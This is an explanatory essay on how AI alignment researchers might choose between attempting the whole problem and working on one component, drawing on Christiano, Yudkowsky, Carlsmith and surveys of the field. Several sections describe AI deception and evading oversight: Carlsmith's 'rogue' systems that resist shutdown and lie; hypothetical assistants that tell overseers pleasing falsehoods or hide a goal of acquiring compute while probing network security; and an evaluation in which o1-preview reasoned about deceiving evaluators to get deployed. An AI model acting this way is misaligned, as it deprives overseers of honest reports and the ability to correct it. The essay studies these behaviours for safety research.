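# Working on the whole AI alignment problem or on one piece of it: how to make the choice

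## What the choice is and the terms needed to discuss it

The alignment problem is how to build highly capable AI systems that reliably do what their developers intend and do not escape human control. Researchers who work on it have to decide how much of it to take on. Some look for a method that, if it worked, would be enough to make AI systems safe to use even when they are far more capable than today's. Others work on one part, such as finding out what goes on inside a neural network or helping people supervise work they cannot check themselves. Many projects fall in between, so the choice is a matter of degree. It still matters, because a researcher at one end can spend years on work that a colleague at the other end thinks is nearly useless.

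### The alignment problem, and what would count as solving it

Paul Christiano, who used to lead the alignment team at OpenAI, explains the problem through delegation. In a conversation with Daniel Filan on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, the worry is that people hand a great deal of thinking over to AI systems and the systems then don't do what people want. The obvious remedy is to take the work back, and Christiano sees two obstacles to that. If delegating to AI is much the most efficient way to get things done, people have nothing comparable to fall back on, and opting out becomes a hard problem of coordination. People may also be unsure how things are going in the first place. (Imagine a firm whose AI systems write its software, review it and report on the results. Its managers have few independent ways of learning that the reports are false.)

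The word "alignment" evokes a rocket that somebody has to point in a direction once it exists. In *AI alignment* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, preferred the word to "control problem", which suggests a rocket already heading the wrong way that its builders must wrestle with. He also preferred it to "AI safety", which makes the work sound like an optional extra. He argued that engineers have no separate theory of bridge safety for bridges that don't fall down, and that getting good outcomes should likewise be part of what it means to build an advanced AI system. He was objecting to a split between building the machine and making it behave, not claiming that alignment has no parts. The same page lists open problems within alignment, including how to penalise a system for its impact on the world and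 how to give it a goal that allows a shutdown.

Yudkowsky defined the field as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligence so that running it produces good outcomes, and he said that "advanced" and "good" were placeholders for ideas still under debate. This definition is enough to name a field, but it doesn't specify where the problem ends, which one needs to know to judge whether a project addresses all of it.

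Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, proposed an end point in 2025, in the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* His definition starts from two goals:

- Safety means avoiding a loss of control. AI systems "go rogue", in his usage, when they seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about their own motives or taking resources without permission. Control is lost when this happens on such a scale, with so little correction, that rogue systems end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
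- Benefits means getting access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. A superintelligent system is one far better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task where that is possible.

The two goals are in tension because pursuing Benefits can compromise Safety, and Carlsmith sees this tension as the core of the problem. Failing on Safety is failing on alignment, but avoiding that failure isn't enough to solve alignment. Solving it requires achieving both goals, building superintelligent agents, and becoming able to draw out their main useful abilities safely, so that they perform as well as they would if they were trying their best to do the task as asked.

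Carlsmith also describes acceptable results between failure and a solution. Humanity could avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents, and might still get many of the benefits from narrower systems or from large numbers of fast systems only somewhat smarter than people. Or it could handle the problem by building these agents safely but using them only for a limited range of work, such as mathematics research, or only under very tight restrictions. A researcher could do valuable work towards either result without contributing much to a solution in Carlsmith's sense.

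He also leaves several things out of "solving", and these omissions matter most for the choice between the whole and a piece. The main one is what he calls safety at all scales, the ability to safely build more and more powerful agents, up to the most powerful possible. Many researchers who speak of a "scalable" solution mean something like this, sometimes also requiring that the same techniques work throughout. Here, an indefinitely scalable method is one whose designers expect the same techniques to keep working however capable the AI system becomes. Carlsmith thinks people today should not try to foresee every difficulty in achieving safety at all scales, because the first safe superintelligences could do nearly all of the later work, and if they tried their hardest and reported that they could find no safe way further, human researchers would hardly have done better.

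The argument is persuasive, but it assumes that the first superintelligences will be honest and willing helpers, which the early work has to ensure. Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense also wouldn't guarantee that the world avoids catastrophe. Carlsmith acknowledges that one developer could solve it while a rogue system was already loose elsewhere, or while less careful competitors held most of the power. He does not require a solution to keep pace with reckless rivals, prevent loss of control forever, or produce AI systems that share every value people would endorse on reflection.

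Carlsmith's definition of "solving" the problem also excludes a smaller target. Some researchers would settle for safe access to a single capability, as minimal as possible, that its owners could use to make the world safer and so gain time for everything else. His definition is therefore in the middle of a range, and two people who both claim to work on the whole problem may be aiming at quite different things. For example, one may want a method that is good enough for the first superintelligences, which the other would not accept as a solution by itself.

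The following terms can be used to compare projects wherever a person stands in that range. Whole-problem work is research meant to produce a method that would be enough to align systems far more capable than today's. Component work is research on one part of the problem that would not be enough even if it fully succeeded. Incremental work improves the alignment, or the understanding, of current and slightly stronger systems. Component work and incremental work often overlap, but someone can also study a narrow difficulty that will arise only in systems nobody has built yet.

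Christiano's capability amplification proposal is an example of whole-problem work. In it, a person aided by copies of an AI system gives better answers than either would alone. Developers train a new system to match those answers, then repeat the cycle with the stronger system. If each round kept the system trying to help, developers could use the same method to train systems well beyond human ability.

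Verification, which aims to establish what properties an advanced system has, is an example of component work. It is one of the subgoals Christiano covered in a talk on how the pieces of alignment fit together. Developers could use a perfect test to learn that a system was unsafe, but they would still need a way to build a safe one.

### "Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem"

In 2016 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued publicly over this choice on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. Yudkowsky had written *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page of advice for people new to the subject, and Christiano objected in the comments. One of his complaints was that Arbital did not label posts by author, and copies of the exchange circulate without names. The attribution is still fairly secure. Yudkowsky addresses the critic as the person who came up with act-based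 agents, which is Christiano's idea, and *By Editor*, Arbital's index of pages by author, lists *Approval-based agents* and *Scalable AI Control* under Christiano.

Yudkowsky was addressing newcomers who, soon after meeting the problem, think they have an idea that solves all of it, such as a simple goal to program in, a rule for every developer to follow, or a large diagram of boxes and lines. He advised them to read about why others think the problem is hard, then pick a single subproblem and add some knowledge about it that was not obvious before. They did not have to solve even that subproblem completely. Anyone who still believed in a total solution could show exactly how it dealt with one clearly stated subproblem.

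His reason was that a field makes progress through contributions precise enough that, if one is wrong, someone else can show it today by deriving a consequence that plainly fails. A vague scheme for the whole problem might take twenty years to fail, and until then its supporters and critics can only contradict each other. For the same reason, he recommended finding flaws in other people's proposals. Most proposals in the field fail, so a critic who starts by assuming that a proposal is broken or incomplete is probably right, unlike an inventor who starts by assuming that it works and solves everything. He also cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes's point that people find better solutions if they discuss a problem thoroughly before proposing any, and that they seem to break this rule more often as problems get harder.

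This was advice for beginners, not a policy for the field. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky describes MIRI's plan as gathering people who could map all the theoretical problems between the present and a friendly AI. So someone at MIRI was considering the whole problem, and newcomers could take a piece from the resulting map. That map was in regular use by the time of the argument. *AI Alignment* (Yudkowsky, 2016), the slides for a talk that May, has four parts, one of which is headed "Some AI alignment subproblems".

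Christiano objected that it was very unclear whether the people then working on the problem had the right background assumptions or the right division into parts. (He also thought the page was condescending and likely to put off an experienced machine learning researcher.) He wrote that several plausible approaches would look more like "solving everything at once" than like work on a listed subproblem. His two examples were inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants from how the person behaves, and act-based agents, which choose each action by what their user would want or approve at that moment and have no long-term goal of their own. Both approaches have parts, but these don't match the subproblems on MIRI's list.

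He illustrated this with a story. A community thinks about AI safety by listing what a robot might do wrong, such as injuring someone, offending someone, or stealing. A visitor tells them they need a better account of logical uncertainty, the theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The community is baffled. When the visitor lays out a long agenda that the visitor thinks would solve everything, the community suggests starting with a subproblem, such as keeping robots from injuring people. Christiano admitted that the comparison was unfair, but the visitor did resemble Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, where logical uncertainty was a research topic.

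The story shows that "start with a subproblem" can be bad advice if whoever gives it has divided the problem badly, and nobody in 2016 could be sure of having divided it well. It doesn't weaken the other half of the advice, the demand for crispness. The visitor could still state some claim about logical uncertainty precisely enough for a sceptic to refute it, and the inventor of a scheme for the whole problem could do the same. Christiano raised this point from another side by asking whether MIRI's own agenda was in a state where anybody could find flaws in it. Yudkowsky offered one candidate, utility indifference, which is the attempt to give a system a goal under which it neither gains nor loses when someone switches it off.

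Another Arbital comment in the same dispute describes a different way to arrive at subproblems. The commenter, who found it "weird" to start from a fixed list, would first set everything up as a learning problem, in which a system learns from people to avoid plans with huge side effects, for example. Only then would the commenter pick out the especially difficult and important parts to work on. On this view, working on components is respectable, but somebody needs to sketch the whole problem first, because the sketch determines what the components are.

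Yudkowsky agreed that the page was a problem and probably needed rewriting, and he removed some of the language Christiano had singled out. He said the page was too much an attempt to rescue people who think they have solved the whole problem in fifteen seconds with one trick. In his experience these included some prestigious names, and he asked Christiano what he would do about them. He was still worried about act-based agents, where he suspected Christiano was claiming to solve too much with too simple an idea. But he wrote that "Building a persistent edifice and defending it in detail is fine," and he did not class Christiano's idea with the fifteen-second solutions, because Christiano had put it in a form that others could criticise.

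By the end, neither man opposed whole-problem work as such. They disagreed about how much one simple idea could cover, and about whether the existing list of subproblems deserved any authority. A later exchange on capability amplification concerned a proposal for the whole problem that did meet the standard of crispness. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no concrete setup, and no consistent simultaneous setting of the variables, in which the "whole scheme" works. Christiano replied that the difficulties were all legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of them. Such an objection is hard to raise against a single component, because each part of a scheme may look feasible under its own favourable assumptions, and the problem appears only when all the assumptions have to hold at once. This is one of the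 better reasons for having at least some people work on the whole problem, even if every scheme they produce has a flaw.

### The questions a chooser has to answer

Someone choosing between projects can begin by asking how much of the alignment problem each would solve if it succeeded completely, and for how capable a system. A project's label is a poor guide to this, since the same technique can be a step in a plan for the whole problem or an end in itself.

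One question is whether the problem splits into pieces and, if so, which piece should come first. Christiano's doubts about the 2016 list bear on this question, as does the way the pieces combine. In a conjunctive problem, solving one part brings no benefit until someone has solved all the others, just as a rocket needs its engine, fuel and guidance all to work. In a layered problem, any one working part can prevent the bad outcome, as either a smoke alarm or a sprinkler may save the people in a burning building, so solving a single piece is far more useful.

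Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and a person's timelines are their probability distribution over when it will arrive. The serial depth of a line of research is the calendar time it needs however many people join it, because each step has to wait for the one before. Nate Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, sees this pattern in the history of analysis and quantum physics, where progress had to wait for people with enough technical clarity to grapple with the remaining confusions and enough youth to invent a new way of seeing the problem. Forecasts of AI progress differ widely, and if the short ones are right, research with great serial depth is the most at risk of not finishing in time.

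The choice depends partly on who else will do the work, since a neglected piece may deserve more attention than a crowded one. Researchers may also manage a handover, which means passing unfinished alignment research to AI systems able to continue it. That possibility changes which work is worth people finishing themselves.

Rough answers to these questions let a researcher compare particular projects numerically, mainly to see which guesses most affect the decision. The researcher then needs a way to notice a mistake early. Critics accuse the field as a whole of avoiding its hard problems, and people who attempt the whole problem can lose years for other reasons. An early check is to ask what result, within the next few months, would persuade the researcher to stop.

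## How to place a project between the whole problem and one piece

Whether a project takes on the whole alignment problem depends on what one measures: how many of the known difficulties it addresses (its coverage), the most capable system its method should work for (its reach), how abstract the work is, or whether it aims at a final solution or a milestone on the way (its destination). A project can take on the whole problem by one measure but not by another. Carlsmith's target in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, for example, has full coverage but less than the maximum reach.

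### Coverage

Measuring a project's coverage requires a list of difficulties. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field by Arb Research, uses a list of 13 that David "davidad" Dalrymple published in 2023. The list includes the problems that human values are hard to specify, that goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations, and that a superintelligent system could fool the people supervising it. A project that addresses one item is at one end of the scale, one that addresses all 13 is at the other, and one that addresses six or seven is in the middle.

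Hardly any research agendas reach the midpoint between one piece of the problem and the whole. The reviewers matched 29 agendas with misgeneralised goals, 26 with fooling supervisors and 24 with specifying values. They matched none with the worry that any plan good enough to end the danger may be too complex for people to check. The counts for all 13 difficulties add up to 128 across roughly 70 agendas, so the average agenda addresses fewer than two. Even guaranteed-safe AI, a broad programme in which a system must prove that its outputs meet a formal specification, addresses only five. By this measure nearly everyone works on components, including people who don't see their work that way.

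The counts are rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says its reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from AE Studio complained that the titles listed in the entry on its work appeared to be invented. The list also reflects one view of the field, so Christiano's 2016 complaint applies here too, since an approach that divides the problem differently will score badly. Some items are also outside technical alignment. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) described work on collective intelligence that is "not really" technical AI safety but aims directly at two of the 13 items, including the risk that somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first.

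One could instead count failure modes, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) does for several influential families of techniques. Unlike a count of difficulties, this shows whether two projects would fail for the same reason.

### Reach and the ten levels of difficulty

Projects differ in reach, from methods for current models to methods that scale indefinitely. Many researchers care about a point in between, a system just capable enough to make the rest of the job much easier, for instance by doing alignment research itself. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith calls AI systems of intermediate capability the most direct responsibility of human alignment researchers.

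*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Martin, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to grade methods in this way. It builds on a remark by Chris Olah of Anthropic that alignment could be anything from very easy to impossible. For each level, it names the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI if the problem were that hard.

| Level | What would be enough | What makes it necessary |
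|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, with no clearly bad goals | Systems do the common-sense version of what people ask |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate behaviour in many situations | Crude instructions miss edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback generated by an AI system | Human ratings are too few and too unclear |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, meaning supervision of tasks that unaided people can't check | Systems learn to say what a human judge would approve |
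| 5 | Scalable oversight improved by AI research assistants | People can't devise good enough oversight alone |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network | Systems deceive even when feedback on their behaviour is perfect |
| 7 | Contained experiments on dangerous systems | Systems also evade the interpretability tools |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Abilities grow too suddenly for safe experiments |
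| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Nobody can align deep learning systems |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

The scale is ordinal, so its steps needn't be equal, and Martin guesses that the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large. Past level 3, he assumes, following the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that a strategically aware system with perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to model the raters rather than adopted the goal they had in mind. Past level 7, he assumes, following Soares, that a system suddenly becomes able to escape any attempt to align it.

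A follow-up a year later, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, gives invented examples of the middle levels. An assistant called Helper, at level 4 or 5, tells the truth wherever somebody could soon catch it lying. But when asked whether a new policy will raise the budget deficit, a question no expert can answer, it gives the false answer its overseer would prefer. Better questions would expose it. Planner, at level 6, schedules work in a factory and has a hidden goal of getting more computing power. It behaves impeccably while it studies the network's security and passes up small gains until it is sure of success, so somebody has to look inside it to expose it.

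Real cases are harder to classify. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, told OpenAI's o1-preview to put a given goal above everything else. The model reasoned that it should choose whichever strategy would get it deployed and pursue the goal afterwards. Acting deceptively for a long-term goal belongs at level 6, but supervising the model's reasoning, which belongs at level 4, could have caught it. Apollo also set up this demonstration on purpose, without many of the lower-level safeguards, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with them in place.

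Each level on the scale for placing projects combines how capable a system is with how hard it is to align at that capability. Stephen McAleese suggested plotting the two separately. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* keeps one axis because people who expect alignment to need very complex feedback also tend to think that only very powerful AI systems could make the world safer. Although these opinions tend to go together, a project can still focus on a modestly capable but thoroughly deceptive system, and a researcher who records only a level loses this information.

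Aiming to align a more capable system removes some difficulties, though it adds more than it removes. A vastly superhuman system won't misunderstand what people want, and it could probably say which inputs would make it misbehave, if anyone could get it to answer honestly. But it may reason with concepts that no person can follow.

### Abstraction

At the concrete extreme, a researcher would catalogue one language model's responses to thousands of prompts with no theory of why it gives them, and at the abstract extreme, they would start with why anything exists and try to work towards AI. Researchers could more plausibly make the same mistakes by mapping every neuron of a single model long after the findings have stopped applying to other models, or by building a general theory of algorithms without ever applying it to the systems companies train.

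With unlimited time, researchers could probably solve alignment by starting from either one piece or the whole problem. Someone who studied one model thoroughly would find that much of what they learned carried over to a second model, then to other architectures, and would end up with general principles. Someone who began with philosophy would work down to minds and then to machines. But time is limited, so the sensible midpoint is the narrowest project that would still be enough to solve the problem, if such a project exists.

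Where that midpoint lies depends on what a person believes about AI. If today's language models need only more computing power to become dangerous, a theory of how agents represent the world will come too late. If dangerous systems will work differently from language models, researchers who spend years studying language models may learn little that applies to those systems. So two people who agree on what a project does can still disagree about whether it is too abstract.

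The Arb reviewers make this less subjective by sorting work into categories from the researcher Richard Ngo. Engineering work repeatedly adjusts a system's outputs, behavioural work studies how outputs depend on inputs, cognitive work studies the algorithms inside, and mathematical or philosophical work supplies concepts for the others. A project can also move along this scale. A researcher who notices that several concrete plans fail for the same reason has grounds to study that reason at a more general level, then return to concrete work.

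### Destination

Carlsmith distinguishes the end states described earlier from "waystations", intermediate milestones that can be the main goal of current planning. His examples include a global pause on frontier AI development, whole brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software), safe AI systems that do alignment research, and a large advance in interpretability. He says it should be clear why reaching a good waystation makes the rest of the path much easier. A better score on a safety benchmark usually doesn't meet that standard.

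A commenter on his essay proposed a useful midpoint called an "endgame", a state in which the existential risk from AI is negligible, either permanently or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. A sufficiently long and well-enforced pause would qualify, and a safe automated researcher might, depending on what people did with it.

People who think the alignment problem is extremely hard may still aim at a waystation. MIRI regards the problem as about as hard as it could be. By Carlsmith's account, its leadership favours two waystations, first a global pause and then enhanced human labour, meaning work by people with much greater abilities than anyone has now.

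Carlsmith also gives a reason not to always aim for a solution that would work in the worst case. People can't change how hard the technical problem is, but they can widen the range of difficulties they would survive. He thinks the next researcher or dollar may not be best spent on making civilisation safe even if every technical parameter is as bad as possible, because easier improvements could go undone. But he also finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard, and he objects to plans that amount to dying if it is.

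### Two ways to make the problem smaller

A researcher who finds the whole problem too large can split it into components, or keep all its parts together and restrict the setting. The components include outer alignment, which is getting the training objective to reward what the developers want, and inner alignment, which is getting the trained system to actually pursue that objective. A task in a restricted setting might be to find a training method that gets honest answers from a system slightly smarter than people and used only inside a laboratory.

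The case for restricting the problem starts from a flaw in the split between outer and inner alignment. Suppose someone wraps a dangerous AI system in a harmless shell and calls the whole package "the AI". Any failure now counts as an inner failure, because something inside the package pursued the wrong goal, but the danger is the same. The split depends on where one draws the system's boundary, so it is an unreliable way to divide up research.

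The defect may be quite general. Anyone who studies one component has to assume something about the others. However an abstract problem like "make any powerful system follow human values" is divided, the parts will probably interact in some real settings, and the assumption will fail there. Two researchers can each solve their half and find that the solutions don't work together. Restricting the setting keeps the interacting parts together. For example, Christiano's alternative to the inner and outer split separates low-stakes situations, in which no single mistake is catastrophic, from high-stakes ones. Every situation is one or the other, so a solution for each would point to a solution for all of them.

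Narrowing a project's scope also gives the researcher more assumptions to work with. A critic of any method for arbitrarily capable systems can object that a capable enough system would foresee the method and counter it. This objection isn't decisive, since the method may shape the system before it can reason that way. But when the method is for a particular system in a particular use, the critic has to show that this system could foresee and counter it.

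The drawback is that a result proved under a convenient assumption is useless in settings where the assumption is false, and it may be false everywhere. If switching on any highly capable system could be catastrophic, no situation involving one is low-stakes. The low-stakes problem might still be worth solving as half of the work, but a researcher would also have to do the other half.

A deeper objection is that the core of the problem may be the same in every system, from a map application to a superintelligence: someone asks for something the system could provide, and it provides something else. If so, every restricted version of the problem contains the hard part, and researchers may as well study that part directly. The usual reply is that the same problem can have different solutions. A person checking at the right point can catch a weak system's errors, but this fails with a strong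 system. How much it helps to restrict the problem depends on how alike different capable minds turn out to be, which nobody can measure yet. If it helps a great deal, people will learn to align modest systems long before they understand minds in general, and several groups may deploy such systems without knowing how to keep a whole economy of them safe.

In practice researchers combine restricting the setting with dividing the problem into components. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) builds its agenda around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe in a given use. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk by a team member, describes breaking a broad safety claim into sub-problems that people can work on in parallel. Because the claim already concerns a restricted setting, the team starts with a fairly definite picture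 of how the sub-problems fit together. Carlsmith is more optimistic about dividing the problem in general. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* he writes that the problem now seems to him to have distinct parts, and that he can see how solving each would add up to solving the whole.

### Four research lines on the four scales

The coverage figures below are the Arb reviewers' matches. The other placements are judgements based on the 2025 descriptions of each line of work, and people working on one might reasonably place it a step away from where it is here.

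| Research line | Coverage | Reach | Abstraction | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 1 of 13 | Systems that deceive their supervisors, levels 4 to 6 | Middle | Milestone: reliable supervision |
| Debate | 2 of 13 | Slightly superhuman systems at first, level 5 | Middle | Milestone: safe automated research |
| Interpretability by reverse engineering | 2 of 13 | Systems that behave well and still deceive, level 6 | Fairly concrete | Milestone: understanding of the system |
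| Agent foundations | 3 of 13 | Strong superintelligence, level 8 and up | Very abstract | Final solution, by way of theory |

Eliciting latent knowledge means recovering what a model represents as true from its internal activity, even when its answer is false. For instance, a model might represent internally that it is being tested but leave this out of its answer. Complete success would let people supervise a deceptive model, but they would still need to know what to reward. The reviewers therefore match this research with only one difficulty, that supervisors can be fooled. Not every plan needs it. By the reviewers' account, guaranteed-safe AI can do without it, though it has to solve the related problem of matching the system's concepts to human ones.

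In debate, developers train a system through a game of argument designed so that the winning strategy is to give honest and accurate answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) restricts the setting to a slightly superhuman system that does AI research, including alignment research, inside a company. UK AISI describes debate as solving part of the alignment problem and sets out what has to be added:

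- guarantees about exploration, so that the system actually tries the strategies training is supposed to reward;
- a solution to obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater buries an error where no one can feasibly find it;
- good human input.

With all of these, debate would give outer alignment. Continued training during use would then give enough inner alignment for low-stakes settings. This is work on one component with the missing components written down, so it is much easier to evaluate than a project described only as "helping with oversight".

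Projects that share the label "interpretability" can differ in both concreteness and reach. In reverse engineering, researchers try to break a network into parts and describe the computation each performs, so that they can predict what the model will do in new situations. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* separates this from pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers give up on a complete account and use lightweight tools to monitor and control models, for example to detect hidden goals. The pragmatic work is more concrete but has less reach, because feedback on its tools comes from tasks on existing models.

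Agent foundations researchers look for mathematical definitions of concepts such as agency and optimisation that would hold whatever a mind is made of. The reviewers match this work with only three of the 13 difficulties, and its results in the next few years are likely to be definitions and impossibility proofs. Many people would still call it the purest whole-problem work of the four. It counts as whole-problem work because its definitions would apply to any kind of mind, and because its proponents hope eventually to design systems that stay safe while they modify themselves.

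The reviewers also classify all four lines as aimed at the worst case, in which alignment is about as hard as it could be. So how pessimistic researchers are about the problem doesn't determine whether they work on the whole of it.

### Where the continuum breaks

A project can take a small step on any of the four scales, for example by adding a second difficulty or dropping an assumption about the setting. That supports treating the choice as a matter of degree, but the benefit may not grow in small steps too. A method either suffices for the system people actually build or it doesn't. For example, a method that works only up to level 5 would not align a system that needs level 6.

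Carlsmith uses a simple model to show where this break lies. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. Safety research can extend the range gradually, but what matters is whether the frontier stays inside it. If the range ends even slightly below the frontier, the developer has a system it can't safely run.

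Falling short may be worse than useless. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* points out that an insufficient technique, if it works at all, makes a system look aligned for a while. It often makes the system more useful as well, so it can speed up AI development and hide the problem at the same time. Hence the complaint that everybody more optimistic than oneself is "just working on capabilities". (Whether a partial result has value by itself also depends on whether the problem is conjunctive or layered.)

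Knowing where the break is would settle the matter, but nobody knows, so even researchers who believe the outcome is binary are not making a binary choice. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that level 3 techniques will suffice and a 75% chance that level 6 techniques will. For her, extending the available methods from level 3 to level 6 adds 35 percentage points to the chance of success, and each level on the way adds part of that. A colleague who puts the two chances at 5% and 20% gets 15 points from the same work and still sees an 80% chance that level 6 techniques won't suffice.

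Their guesses should still affect where they start. Olah's advice was to work on whatever lies just past the current frontier of safety research and would otherwise go undone. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* replies that this suits people who think alignment is probably easy. Someone like the colleague may do better to start on the harder levels, unless a technique for an easier level is a necessary step towards the harder ones or nobody else will develop it. That seems right, though it makes the choice depend heavily on a guess that nobody can check well.

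The break is also less sharp than the simple model suggests. Carlsmith lists complications he left out, including that the probability of disaster and the severity of rogue behaviour are both matters of degree. The debate case allows for some proportion of bad outputs, so the same method could be sufficient for low-stakes research inside a company and insufficient for running a power grid. The test also doesn't always apply to a single project. UK AISI expects its theoretical guarantees to be one piece of a safety case, alongside evidence from models' behaviour and internals, so the combination has to be sufficient for a stated system in a stated use. A researcher who can't name the system, the use and the other parts of the combination can't yet say which side of the break the project is on.

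### Placing one's own project

1. Write down the result the project would have if everything went well, in a sentence that a sceptic could show to be false.
2. Take a list of difficulties, such as Dalrymple's 13, and mark only those that this result would remove. Leave out the ones it would merely shed light on.
3. Name the most capable system for which the result should hold, and separately the worst behaviour it should withstand. The ten levels are a reasonable guide to the behaviour.
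4. Say whether the work studies outputs, the link from inputs to outputs, the algorithms inside, or concepts. Then state the belief about future AI systems that makes this the right level of abstraction.
5. Name the end state or milestone the result leads to, and say why the path from there is easier.
6. List every assumption about the setting and every other component the plan relies on. For each component, note whether anyone is working on it.
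7. Ask whether the result, together with those components, would be enough for the system named in step 3. If the answer is yes, the project belongs to a plan for that system, however narrow it looks. If it is no, find the least addition that would make it yes, and decide whether to include it or to find someone who will.

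## How to tell whether the problem splits, and which piece to take first

How much each component of a plan is worth depends on what people gain if they solve only some of the components, and on whether they can solve them separately at all. A researcher should settle both questions before choosing a first piece, because "start with the hardest part" is good advice for only some problems.

### What a partial solution is worth

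Take a plan with three parts. Researchers have a 0.9 chance of solving each of the first two and a 0.1 chance of solving the third, and for now assume that success on one part doesn't change the chances on the others. If the problem is conjunctive, the plan works only when all three parts do, so its chance of success is

p₁ × p₂ × p₃ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

If the problem is layered, the plan fails only when all three parts fail, so its chance of failure is

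(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009.

| Improvement | Conjunctive: success rises by | Layered: failure falls by |
|---|---|---|
| Weak part from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| One strong part from 0.9 to 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

In the conjunctive case, improving the weak part by ten points is worth nine times as much as improving a strong part by ten points, so the weak part is the better one to take first. In the layered case, the strong part is the better choice by the same ratio.

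The two improvements rarely take the same amount of work, though the table compares them as if they did. Raising a part that nobody understands from 0.1 to 0.2 may take a decade. If that takes more than nine times as much work as perfecting a strong part, improving the strong part gains more for the same work, even when the problem is conjunctive.

Independence is the other doubtful assumption, and in the layered case it can leave out most of the risk. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the AI system is deceptive enough to defeat all three layers at once. The chance of failure is then about 0.108 instead of 0.009, and perfecting one layer against ordinary failures only lowers it to 0.1. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so the work should focus on that cause. In a conjunctive problem, dependence can help. If the insight that solves the weak part would also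 help with the other two, multiplying the separate chances of success understates the overall chance.

People disagree about which case applies to alignment. Johannes C. Mayer, in *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, assumes it is conjunctive. He imagines an agenda that would solve alignment if researchers solved problems A, B and C, but they are unsure whether they can solve C. If they can't, the time they spent on A is wasted. A is especially tempting when it gives quick feedback, because people working on it always feel they are making progress. Mayer makes an exception for work on A that helps with C or shows how tractable C is.

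A commenter objected that a frightening C is usually a reason to reconsider the goal. The commenter would go straight to C only if there were reason to think the whole problem solvable, if most of the value could not be had without the hardest part, and if there were no easy way to check that the approaches to A and B work. The commenter thinks these three conditions almost never hold together.

The commenter's example is a company that matches parents with daycare centres. It has to balance supply and demand in each area, vet the carers, and show every user a calendar that is always available and always correct. Computer networks are known to be unable to guarantee both, because when a connection breaks, a system must sometimes give up one or the other. A founder who started with the calendar problem would make no progress. But such breaks are rare and a slightly out-of-date calendar is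 good enough, so the company can prosper without solving it.

For alignment, the commenter's A was finding out what a model has learned about the world, and B was measuring how far a given input lies from the model's training data. C was the principal-agent problem, which is how to get someone who acts for you to act in your interest. Mayer replied that a company can earn a bit more money by solving a problem a bit better, but he thinks a partial solution to alignment has no such benefit. If people deploy a powerful system after solving 90% of the problem, he expects it to be "approximately 0% aligned" and to kill them. He also objected that C was the whole alignment problem under another name. A proper list of subproblems should contain nothing that the others make unnecessary.

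The commenter agreed that solving C would be most of a solution, but was pessimistic because a large share of the world economy already goes toward limiting the harm done by agents who can't be fully trusted. Anyone who solved C robustly could therefore earn trillions, and nobody has done it. The commenter expected A and B to have some value even if C is never solved, because they could strengthen an imperfect solution to C or be combined with a substitute for one.

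This last point exposes a gap in Mayer's argument. If a list has no unnecessary items, every item is needed *for that plan*, but not necessarily for alignment, since a different list might also be enough. Suppose someone finds a substitute for C, the weak part in the example above, with only a 0.2 chance of working. The chance of success becomes 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.227. That gain of 0.146 is larger than the gain from doubling the chance that C works. Looking for a way around C can therefore be a sound response to a plan that needs every part to work, provided that one exists.

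Mayer's argument about partial credit is stronger, at least for some systems. The commenter thought the crux was whether a single self-improving agent will take control of everything, or whether no one agent will ever be able to determine the future by itself. If people can still catch and correct a system after it misbehaves, monitoring, testing and good training each give them another chance, and the problem is largely layered. If people can't recover from the first serious failure, a gap in any necessary part is fatal. The same components can therefore be layered for one system and conjunctive for a more capable one, so a researcher has to answer the payoff question for the system the project is about.

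### When many problems must all go right

When every part of a problem must be solved, the hardest part isn't always the one to work on. Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, considers the existential problems that would remain after researchers had solved alignment. His incomplete list of eight includes misuse, the welfare of AI systems, the gradual disempowerment of humanity, and moral error. He thinks that getting even one of them wrong could be catastrophic, and that most lines of research address only one. He thinks researchers might get lucky with one problem but are extremely unlikely to solve them all before transformative AI arrives.

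He concludes that people should stop assuming that direct research is the right approach and look for whatever raises the odds of solving all the problems together. He considers research into which approach to take, a pause in frontier AI development, building human-level assistants before anything stronger, and steering a superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. He prefers a pause but doubts it is achievable.

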